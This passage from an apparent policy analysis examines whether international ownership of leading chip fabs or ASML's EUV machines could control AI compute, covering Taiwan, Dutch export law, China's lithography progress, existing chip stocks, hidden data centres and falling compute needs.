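Many people in Taiwan believe that its chip industry acts as a "silicon shield", because the United States depends on the fabs too much to let China take or destroy them. The Stimson Center reports that Taiwanese trust in the United States has fallen because of the Trump administration's push to bring chipmaking home. The administration wants domestic plants to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, and Taiwan has called a 40 percent shift of capacity "impossible". In January 2026 Taiwanese companies still committed to investing $250 billion in the United States, with another $250 billion in credit from their government.

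Taiwan also limits which processes its chipmakers can use abroad. In late 2025 officials described the rule as "N-2", meaning that a foreign plant must be at least two generations behind the best one in Taiwan. An international owner would instead have to put leading plants in several countries to pass the seizure test, and each new plant abroad would weaken the shield.

Shared ownership would probably give more governments a reason to defend Taiwan, but the effect might be small, since foreigners already own most of TSMC's shares and losing a dividend is much less serious than losing a supply of chips. Taiwan would be more likely to agree to the sale if it came with a formal security guarantee, but the United States has avoided giving one for decades and China would see it as a provocation. Taiwan would also never accept Chinese votes on how to run its most important company. The TSMC design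 therefore looks close to impossible if China is to be a member.

Multinational ownership of ASML's machines would be less sensitive for Taiwan than ownership of the fabs, because leasing the machines to TSMC would leave its shares, staff and process recipes where they are. But the multinational body could still withhold new machines from TSMC, so Taiwan would want a vote.

### Dutch and American power over ASML

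ASML cannot export an EUV machine without a Dutch licence, and it has never received one for China. The United States also has influence over exports because the machines contain American parts. An international body would own the machines but could not ship them if either government objected. The treaty would therefore have to commit both governments to license the export of any machine the body allocated.

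Dutch ministers might see some benefit in this, since a treaty would give the Netherlands a formal vote on questions that Washington now tries to settle alone. In November 2026 their government told Politico that the MATCH Act's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It objected on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, 2026, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*). The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The Netherlands also has decades of experience with this kind of arrangement, since it hosts part of Urenco. But the Dutch government objects to one foreign state controlling ASML's exports, and it may not want a committee of foreign states to control them either.

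The Netherlands has also shown that it will override a foreign owner. In September 2025 it used a 1952 emergency law to take powers over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese parent company. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Nexperia's European side meanwhile stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. Both halves of the company suffered, and neither government had enough legal power to make the half outside its territory cooperate. An international owner of ASML would need a treaty barring the host from using such laws against it, and the host might still ignore the treaty.

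### Would China join?

China would gain a lot from a share of EUV capacity, because it can't buy any now. Even a modest allocation would let its companies make chips that they can currently make only expensively or not at all.

In return, China would have to stop developing its own EUV machines and leading fabs, and trust a body in which the United States and its allies held most of the technology. Iran's experience with Eurodif shows the risk of owning a share of a plant in another country. The order of events would also matter, as it did to the Soviet Union in 1946. If China had to halt its programme first and receive machines later, the United States could benefit from the halt and then withdraw from the agreement.

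The body could answer this by leasing EUV machines to a fab in China early on. This would be less risky than it sounds because the machines depend on servicing. If China expelled the service engineers, the machines' performance would decline, whereas centrifuges would keep spinning. Chinese engineers might still take a machine apart and learn how to copy it. How much they could learn that way is uncertain, because much of the difficulty lies in making parts such as the mirrors. American officials would be taking a large risk by relying on that difficulty, and they are currently trying to stop ASML from servicing even its older machines in China.

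### Know-how, concentrated power and slower progress

A jointly owned fab would leak more know-how than jointly owned lithography would. TSMC's customers never see most of its recipes, but a partner's engineers would have to know them to help run the plant, and they could take that knowledge home. The owners could keep partners out of the operation, as in the "black box" enrichment plants, but the partners would then be investing in something they can't examine. EUV machines are nearly black boxes already, since TSMC has used them for years without learning how to build one.

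A single owner of the leading fabs could also deny advanced processors to any country or company, and whoever controlled its votes would hold that power. Abecassis and colleagues argue that states without frontier AI must choose between depending on those that have it and falling behind. If one body owned all the fabs, nearly every state would face the same choice over chips. The treaty could forbid the body to train models or keep chips for itself, but a group of members that controlled its votes might change the rules. Owning only the EUV machines carries less of this risk, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel would remain separate companies, and a customer that one of them turned away could try another.

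Progress would probably slow if the three chipmakers merged under one owner. TSMC invests more than $60 billion a year partly because a competitor might catch up, while a body with no competitors would have less reason to hurry and many governments to consult. This is an advantage for people who want AI to develop more slowly, but it would also delay better phones, laptops and scientific computers. Changing ASML's owner would do less harm to innovation, as long as its customers stayed independent and the body let them buy its machines. ASML has always been the only maker of EUV machines, and it has kept improving them because its customers compete with one another and pay for faster ones.

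## What happens as more countries learn to make advanced chips

An international owner of fabs or EUV machines would control the supply of advanced chips only as long as nobody else could make them. TSMC and its established competitors are building fabs in new countries, still using ASML's machines, while China is trying to build a supply chain that needs neither TSMC nor ASML. Only China's effort would create a supplier that the international owner couldn't cut off.

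### Established companies in new countries

TSMC already makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona, and its first fab in Japan, at Kumamoto, makes older kinds of chips. Taiwanese companies promised in January 2026 to invest in the United States as part of a trade agreement in which Washington lowered its tariffs on Taiwanese goods. Intel makes its most advanced chips in Arizona, Samsung is building a leading-edge fab in Texas, and Rapidus plans to start volume production in northern Japan in 2027.

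An international body that owned ASML's EUV machines could lease them to a fab in Arizona as easily as to one in Tainan. Rapidus will be a new maker of leading-edge chips, but the body could still refuse it machines, spare parts and engineers.

More sites would make a seizure less damaging, which is why the 1946 consultants wanted atomic plants in several countries. But advanced chipmaking is spreading slowly. Taiwan's N-2 rule keeps TSMC's newest process at home, where capacity is growing fast and is expected to reach 100,000 2-nanometre wafers a month (TechNode, *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers*, 2026). The proposed Texas plant wouldn't make 2-nanometre chips until 2031.

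Each new country that hosts advanced fabs is another government that has to sign the treaty. If the United States made most of its own advanced processors in the 2030s, it would also have much less to lose by refusing to join an international body that owned the fabs, or by leaving it later.

### What SMIC makes without EUV

SMIC is the only Chinese contract chipmaker with a 7-nanometre-class process in production, and it has no EUV machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to immersion DUV machines that Chinese companies bought from ASML and stockpiled before export restrictions took effect.

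SMIC's newest process, N+3, makes the Kirin 9030 processor for Huawei's phones. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) found that the finest wires on this chip are 32.5 nanometres apart, closer than the 36 nanometres on Intel's latest processors. But the transistors are only as dense as those of TSMC's N6, a variant of its 7-nanometre process. A treaty that set its limit by wire spacing alone would therefore treat SMIC's process as more advanced than Intel's, so transistor density is the better measure.

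TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that N+3 will give low yields on data-centre AI chips, whose dies are much larger than a phone processor's. SMIC is also developing a 5-nanometre process. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cite estimates that the process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 percent. CEIAS says that, on paper, the best Chinese AI chips are closer to what Nvidia sold about five years ago than to its current products.

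SMIC has no trouble selling what it makes. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes chip designers queuing for a limited number of wafers. SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and the company told customers to expect higher prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, but it is still much smaller than TSMC, which took in $122 billion in 2025.

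### How many AI chips that could mean

Suppose a fab processes 1,000 wafers a month, and each wafer has room for about 60 large AI dies. The number of working dies depends on the yield:

| Yield | From 1,000 wafers a month | From 20,000 | From 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 12,000 | 240,000 | 720,000 |
| 40 percent | 24,000 | 480,000 | 1,440,000 |
| 80 percent | 48,000 | 960,000 | 2,880,000 |

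The last column is roughly SMIC's whole advanced capacity. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative. Phone processors take much of that capacity, so the middle column, in which a third goes to AI, is closer to what SMIC might do.

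Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, reportedly wants 1.6 million dies in 2026. Even at a 20 percent yield, that would take only about 11,000 wafers a month. If each die were only as fast as an A100, a year's supply would have 64 times the computing power of the chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has been much harder to get. Its Ascend 910C chip joins two processor dies to eight stacks of HBM. Before American controls closed the main supply routes, China bought about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million of these chips. Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out around the end of 2025. They thought CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

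At the lower figure, Huawei could use 500,000 processor dies in a year. At a 20 percent yield, SMIC could make that many from about 3,500 wafers a month, less than 6 percent of its estimated capacity. Doubling the yield would then reduce the number of wafers needed without increasing the number of finished chips.

CXMT has since postponed its HBM3, a generation of memory that came out in the West in 2022, to the second half of 2026, according to Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. Its stock market listing may soon give it more money to spend. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expected the listing to be the largest ever by a Chinese chip company. But Epoch AI argues that even much greater domestic memory production wouldn't close the gap in the number of chips.

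Chinese designers can also compensate for poor yields by making smaller dies and joining them in the package, an approach that TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* examines. Under the simple yield formula, a defect rate that leaves 20 percent of 8-square-centimetre dies working leaves 45 percent of 4-square-centimetre dies working. A wafer holds twice as many of the smaller dies, so it produces 54 working ones, equivalent to 27 large dies, compared with 12 if all the dies were large. Extra wiring between dies and failed packages reduce this gain, and the approach does not ease the memory shortage.

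In the longer run, SMIC's output depends on lithography machines, and Chinese companies own more of these than SMIC's current output suggests. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought close to 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024 alone. A machine that printed 275 wafers an hour continuously would make 2.4 million exposures a year. If each 7-nanometre wafer needed 100 immersion exposures, 90 such machines could support about 180,000 wafers a month, three times the estimate for SMIC in 2026. The actual number would be lower, because machines stop for repairs, many of these are used for older chips, and a fab needs more than lithography machines. But the Chinese government could move some of the machines to advanced production if it cared enough about AI.

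### Home-built DUV machines

In July 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai started producing immersion DUV machines, as The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, founded in 2023. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and SMIC and CXMT were among the expected buyers.

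ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, so five machines would equal about 4 percent of its output and 20 about 15 percent. By contrast, Chinese companies already sell etching and deposition equipment in large quantities (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Reuters' source said that Aishengna's machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that a handful of machines is little evidence that they can print thousands of wafers quickly, accurately and without breaking down.

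China's machines may also depend on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Huawei is funding and coordinating the DUV effort. The leading machine, which SMIC and Huawei are both testing, comes from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. It uses projection lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Aishengna has taken in engineers from Yuliangsheng and shares its address, so Aishengna's machines may well have the same design.

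If the lenses come from old ASML machines, every new Chinese machine uses up an old one, and production can't grow far until Chinese companies make good enough lenses themselves. In that case, control over Zeiss would still give an international owner some control over China.

### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025) reported that scientists in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine, which former ASML engineers reverse-engineered from the company's design, fills nearly an entire factory floor. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. According to Asia Times, the government wanted chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

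The prototype depends on foreign parts too. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* describes how the team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others secondhand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart to learn how to copy them.

In October 2026 a Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source of just over 15 watts. The company says that 90 percent of the components are Chinese and that it needs three to five years to commercialise the technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's first machine for volume production had a source of about 250 watts and printed about 125 wafers an hour. If the printing rate is proportional to the source's power, a machine with a 15-watt source would print seven or eight wafers an hour. A complete machine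 also needs mirrors, wafer stages and control software.

Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, interviewed South Korean specialists who suspected that China's announcements of EUV progress were partly political. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought China might be trying to persuade the United States that its restrictions were pointless. He said China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

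### When China might have its own machines

The best public forecast, by AI Futures Project, is based on ASML's history. AI Futures Project measured how long the world's chip industry took to go from starting work on each technology to large-scale production, and added that time to the date China's programme started. It also matched China's latest prototypes to old ASML machines and counted how many more years ASML had needed from there.

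| Milestone | Starting point in China | Years the same step took elsewhere | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV machines in large-scale 7-nanometre production | National programme, from 2002 or 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032 to 2038 |
| The same | Prototype of 2025, judged similar to ASML's of 2007 | 8 to 11 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV machines in large-scale 5-nanometre production | National programme, from 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038 to 2044 |
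| The same | Prototype of 2025, judged similar to ASML's of 2006 to 2008 | 12 to 14 | 2037 to 2039 |

According to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), the investment bank UBS is more optimistic about DUV but agrees that EUV is unlikely within a decade. The two DUV forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a factory can mass-produce immersion machines years before those machines are good enough for 7-nanometre chips. The government's target of 2028 also conflicts less with the forecasts than it seems to, because volume production can come long after the first machines. ASML shipped its first demonstration EUV machines in 2006, but TSMC didn't start volume production at 5 nanometres until 2020. China could make a few chips with EUV in 2030 and still be most of a decade from a useful supply.

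ASML's history is weak evidence because it is only one case, and China's path will differ. Chinese engineers already know which approaches worked, so they can skip steps such as ASML's attempt to use xenon as its light source before it settled on tin. China has also hired former ASML staff, hacked the company more than once, and set up a $48 billion chip fund with lithography among its targets. AI can already help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, and better AI could cut the number of physical experiments.

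Chinese suppliers have far less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf, and a delay in one component holds up the whole machine. Chinese companies make less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings that even DUV machines need. SMIC also has less to teach a toolmaker than TSMC had.

AI Futures Project doesn't estimate how much AI will speed up development. If its dates turn out to be too late, this is the most likely reason. For planning a treaty, the late 2030s is a reasonable central guess for when China will have its own EUV lithography, but the early 2030s is a real possibility.

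### Do export controls slow China down or push it forward?

American export controls keep advanced chipmaking concentrated, and an international owner would need it to stay that way. But the controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chipmaking machines, and doing so would eventually end the owner's control over advanced chipmaking.

The evidence that the controls have worked so far is fairly good. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's output at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led chip industry. Patel and colleagues calculated that, with enough memory, China could make over 5 million Ascend 910C chips in 2026 instead of about 300,000. All of them want tighter controls, but they also have the most reason to point out where the controls fail, and they list several failures.

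TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei in breach of American rules. For most of 2024 and 2025, these dies supplied much of China's leading AI chip programme. Concentrated production is only useful if the producer knows who its customers are, and an international owner could be fooled about this as TSMC was.

Advance notice of export controls has also given buyers time to stockpile. Samsung rushed memory shipments to China in December 2024, between the announcement of the American controls on 2 December and the compliance deadline on 31 December. The Netherlands extended its controls on DUV machines about two years after the American rules of 2022, and Chinese companies used the time to stock up. A treaty on international ownership would probably take years to negotiate, and every government that expected to lose by it could spend those years buying machines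 and memory.

Critics of the controls argue that they have helped Chinese toolmakers. Before the controls, Chinese fabs had little reason to buy local lithography machines. SMEE, the older of China's two main lithography companies, built a 90-nanometre machine in 2011 and sold almost none. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to run such a machine in its fab. Toolmakers improve their machines by watching them print real wafers, and the controls give Chinese fabs a reason to put up with the bad early versions. Liu (2026) reported in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* that analysts considered ASML's dominance safe unless the United States stepped in.

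The same thing has happened with other equipment. The memory company YMTC got about half of its machines from American suppliers before restrictions hit it in 2022, and is now moving towards fabs equipped mostly by Chinese companies. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes industry observers who call the shift irreversible whatever Washington does, but it was published in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with a strong interest in promoting that view.

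However, China was trying to build its own lithography machines before the controls began. It founded SMEE in 2002 to make DUV machines and made EUV a national goal in 2015, four years before the Dutch government blocked the first EUV sale. Lifting the controls now wouldn't end the programme, and would give China far more chips in the meantime. The controls probably reduce China's chip output a lot this decade, while leading it to develop its own machines somewhat sooner in the next.

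The trade-off gets worse as the controls move to older equipment. DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own engineers, and Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to end that maintenance. This would threaten the chips that Chinese fabs make today, but it would also force those fabs to get Aishengna's machines working.

*The Closing Window* advises letting equipment spread only to countries likely to accept inspections. That is sensible for Japan or Germany, but governments change. In 1974 Iran was an American ally and a signatory of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and would easily have passed this test. The advice also denies EUV machines to China, which fails the test now. Once China has built its own, it will have less reason to accept inspections in return for someone else's. If an international owner means to offer China leased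 machines, the offer will be worth less to China each year it is delayed.

### Ways around EUV

China, or any other country, might also learn to make the most advanced chips without copying ASML's machine. Most of the alternatives replace only the light source. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, using a method called steady-state microbunching, and have reportedly received money for a test site at Xiongan. An American company, xLight, plans to feed light into ASML's existing machines from a laser driven by an accelerator. Either approach could produce much more power than the vaporised tin ASML uses now. But a country would still need the mirrors and the rest of the machine, and an accelerator next to a fab would be hard to hide.

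X-ray lithography is a bigger departure. X-rays have a shorter wavelength than EUV light, and several companies explored them in the 1990s before the industry chose EUV. The American startup Substrate has returned to the idea. AI Futures Project considers Substrate's plan more speculative than xLight's.

Nanoimprint lithography doesn't need fine optics. A machine presses a patterned stamp into a soft coating on the wafer, so the size of the features depends on the stamp, not on a wavelength of light. Canon started selling such a machine in 2023 and says it can print lines 14 nanometres wide. But because the stamp touches the wafer, any dirt or damage on the stamp can spoil one die after another. AI processors are among the least suitable products for this method because their dies are large. Memory suits it better because it has repetitive patterns and spare circuits.

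None of these methods looks likely to reach volume production before the Shenzhen prototype. But a treaty should still cover them, because a rule that reserved "any fab using EUV" for international control would miss a fab that used X-rays or stamps. Fedasiuk and Torres propose defining controlled DUV machines by what they can do, including how accurately they align successive layers. A treaty could define every kind of lithography machine the same way.

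### When a reserved stage without China stops being one

If the reserved stage is making logic chips with EUV, a treaty without China would today cover every plant in the world that does this. On a strict definition, the stage would no longer be reserved once the first Chinese EUV fab entered volume production, probably in the late 2030s. China could then sell chips, and perhaps chipmaking machines, to states that the international owner had turned away, as Khan's network did with centrifuges.

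In practice the treaty could fail much earlier, because China can make AI chips with DUV. How much earlier depends on how tightly the owner limits its own members. Suppose China now makes 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as everyone else, after allowing for their quality, in line with the figure from Fedasiuk and Torres. SMIC's advanced capacity should grow by about a third a year between 2025 and 2027 if Patel and colleagues are right. At that rate, the number of years China needs to multiply its output by g is

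n = ln(g) / ln(1.33)

| AI chips that the owner lets members have each year | Growth China needs to match them | Years |
|---|---|---|
| As many as today | 50 to 100 times | 14 to 16 |
| Half as many | 25 to 50 times | 11 to 14 |
| A tenth as many | 5 to 10 times | 6 to 8 |

These numbers are rough. Better yields would shorten the times, and a lasting memory shortage would lengthen them. China would also need more DUV machines to keep growing for that long, so the members would have to maintain their export controls and hope that Aishengna made slow progress. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact growth rate. If the owner kept its fabs running at full speed and only wanted to know where the chips went, it could ignore China for a decade or more. But if it cut production hard to slow AI down, China would have the larger supply in the early 2030s, before China had a working EUV fab.

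Members would anticipate this and would probably loosen the limits or leave. A plan to restrict output therefore needs China to join at the start or within a few years. The treaty would then also have to cover China's DUV fabs and the factories that build its lithography machines.

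## What fab control misses: existing chips and falling compute needs

Even a treaty that covered every fab, including China's, would control only the supply of new chips. Chips already in data centres would keep working, and better algorithms would let developers do more with them each year.

### The chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's figures, put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

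These figures are in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates each chip by how many 8-bit operations it can do per second relative to Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. The total covers chips the largest designers have sold since 2022, including those that owners have since retired.

The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total grows at the same rate, so the stock should reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with about 30 million of them added that year. This is a rough extrapolation, but other evidence supports it. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter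 of 2026, about a tenth of everything sold up to the end of 2025.

Most of this stock would be easy to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and about 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. The rest would be harder to find. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, so it probably counts most of them under other owners.

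*The Closing Window* warns that states might stockpile chips if they expect a ban, and that they may refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres. It concludes that new chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold.

### How long before a halt is felt

AI chips generally last several years, though Epoch AI notes that their exact lifespan is controversial. Many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use.

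The stock is also very young, because sales have grown so fast. If the total grows 2.5 times a year, the share of it that is more than *a* years old is

share = 2.5^(−a)

So about 60 percent of the chips are less than a year old, and 84 percent are less than two. Suppose every fab stopped making AI chips at the end of 2026, and each chip failed at exactly five years old. About 95 percent of the stock would still be working after two years, 85 percent after three and 61 percent after four. The rest would fail during the fifth year. Real failures would be more spread out, and owners who couldn't buy replacements would take better care of their chips. If chips lasted seven years, each stage of the decline would come two years later.

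An international owner might instead keep the fabs running and decide who gets the chips. Its influence would then depend on how quickly the new chips came to provide more total computing power than the existing ones.

| AI chip production under the treaty | Time until the new chips match the old stock |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5 times a year | 9 months |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 20 months |
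| Falls to a tenth of the 2026 level | 17 years |

If the owner of the fabs allowed rapid growth, it would control half the world's AI computing power in less than a year. But if it cut production by 90 percent to slow AI down, it would have much less influence, because existing chips would provide most of the computing power until they wore out. A treaty to limit total computing power would therefore have to cover existing chips from the start.

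### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide this task into three problems and examine how each changes as dangerous models need less compute.

| Problem | Solved when | Effect of falling compute needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape from the control regime | No monitored site breaks the agreement | More sites to monitor, at higher cost |
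| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | Every new chip goes to a monitored site | Tracking still works, but secret fabs eventually become feasible |
| Detecting hidden capacity | Inspectors know of every site large enough to matter | Sites become too small to find |

Each policy has an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of compute, in FLOP or a similar measure, at which the policy stops working. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips, inspectors only have to find very large sites. If 1,000 chips are enough, a method that finds only large sites no longer works.

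A lower limit would bring in more sites, but there is no clear point at which monitoring known sites would fail, because the same methods would work at each one. Inspectors could watch the chips with cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power to the whole building.

Tracking new chips is similarly robust, because so few plants make them. In the worst case governments could stop production.

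Inspectors don't know where to look for undeclared chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software examining satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are also more numerous. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. A site of that size uses no more electricity than many ordinary businesses.

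The 10-megawatt limit is already uncomfortably high. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At a third of that speed, 10,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in about ten weeks.

These results are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They expect further tracing would leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for worldwide, which gives a very rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Any actual hidden cluster would almost certainly be much smaller, because those chips are probably scattered among many owners.

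The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is admittedly thin. It comes mainly from one open-source project, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Informants and sales records could also help, although small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records. But there is little doubt that smaller sites are generally harder to find.

Control of fabs would make the search for hidden chips easier. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to find the hidden stock only once, when the agreement began, because nobody could add to it afterwards. The stock would also shrink as chips failed. This is a strong argument for controlling production, though tracking chips could achieve the same thing without a change of ownership.

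Fab controls would eventually weaken too, once a smaller and simpler fab could secretly supply enough chips for a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a fab to remain larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips, so the search for hidden data centres would fail before fab controls did. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which an international body could do most easily if it owned the lithography machines.

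### How fast compute needs fall

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a training run needs N chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs

chips = N / r^t

The table applies this to a run that needs 100,000 H100s today, assuming its length stays the same in later years. The middle column uses a rate of 10 for comparison.

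| Years from now | Falling 3 times a year | Falling 10 times a year | Falling 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 10,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 100 | Less than 1 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 10 | Less than 1 |

The run would drop below 10,000 H100s, the size that satellites can reliably find, in just over two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest. Nobody knows whether rates near the top of the range can last, and some improvements may help large runs more than small ones. But even the slowest rate would be a serious problem for a treaty meant to last a decade or two.

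Falling compute needs also weaken controls that cover only leading-edge fabrication. TSMC makes the H100 with EUV, so only the international owner would be allowed to make it. The A100, which doesn't need EUV, does about a third as many operations per second. On paper, 320,000 A100-class chips could do the work of 100,000 H100s. A DUV line that processed 1,000 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield would take more than two years to make that many chips. After four years of progress at the slowest rate, about 3,900 would be enough, and the same line could make them in ten days.

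As compute needs fall, chips made on older processes would also become sufficient. TSMC made Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, on a 12-nanometre process. It does about an eighth as many operations per second as the H100, so by the fourth year roughly 10,000 of them would match the 1,200 H100s. Slow links between chips and shortages of fast memory would make such a cluster perform worse than this. Even so, the treaty would have to keep extending its controls to older processes, and each extension would cover more fabs that make ordinary electronics.

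The boundary's value can also be measured by how long better algorithms would take to cancel it out. Nvidia's B200 is about seven times as fast as an A100. Better algorithms would make up that difference in less than two years if they cut the computing needed to train a given model by a factor of 3 each year, and in about six months if they cut it by a factor of 60. The leading fabs also make far more chips than anyone else. A country outside the treaty with 1 percent of the members' computing power would need about four years at the slower rate, or just over one at the faster rate, before it could train the model that members can train today.

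The existing stock also becomes more useful as algorithms improve. In the earlier example, 61 percent of the chips still work four years after production halts. If the compute needed to train a model of today's standard fell by a factor of 3 each year, those chips could train about 49 times as many such models as the whole stock could when the halt began.

For this reason, *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. They could regularly interview the relatively few researchers capable of advancing the frontier. But a state might refuse to open its classified programmes, and restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research. Owning the fabs would give an international body no direct way to enforce such rules.

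### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Someone who couldn't get AI chips might try to train a model on ordinary devices. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that even the Chinese government couldn't link that many in secret.

That argument is convincing for now, because ordinary devices have too little memory and exchange data too slowly to be nearly as useful as their raw speed suggests. The largest successful training run spread over separate locations has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than ordinary devices.

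The argument will get weaker if compute needs keep falling. If they fall by a factor of three each year, the share of the world's phones and computers needed to train a model of today's standard would drop to between 0.06 and 0.12 percent in four years. Assuming there are about eight billion of these devices, the number needed would fall from 400–800 million to 5–10 million, which is fewer than a large phone company sells in a month.

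Alexander expects that, at current growth rates, consumer chips will reach Plan A's threshold for limits, about twice today's level, in the mid-2030s. But halving the compute needed through better algorithms has the same effect as doubling the number of devices, and even at the slowest rate, developers achieve that halving in less than eight months. The threshold therefore makes sense only if Plan A's separate effort to slow the discovery of better algorithms succeeds.

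Gaming cards are a more immediate concern than phones, because they already do large parallel calculations. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds it very hard to write a technical definition that separates gaming cards from data-centre chips without leaving loopholes for chip designers. It advises the US government to keep its existing distinction for now, which depends partly on how companies market the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, so their confidence in tracking new chips doesn't extend to these cards.

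*The Closing Window* suggests that control through computing hardware would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need only one after about ten and a half years at the slowest rate of progress, or a little under three at the fastest. A gaming card is weaker than an H100, so it would take somewhat longer before one card was enough. Both estimates assume that progress continues at the same rate until compute needs have fallen 100,000-fold, which is far from certain.

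If someone worked out how to build gaming cards and phone processors that can't train AI, an international owner of EUV fabs could refuse to make any other kind. This would not affect the billions of devices already in use.

### Would new chips still decide who leads?

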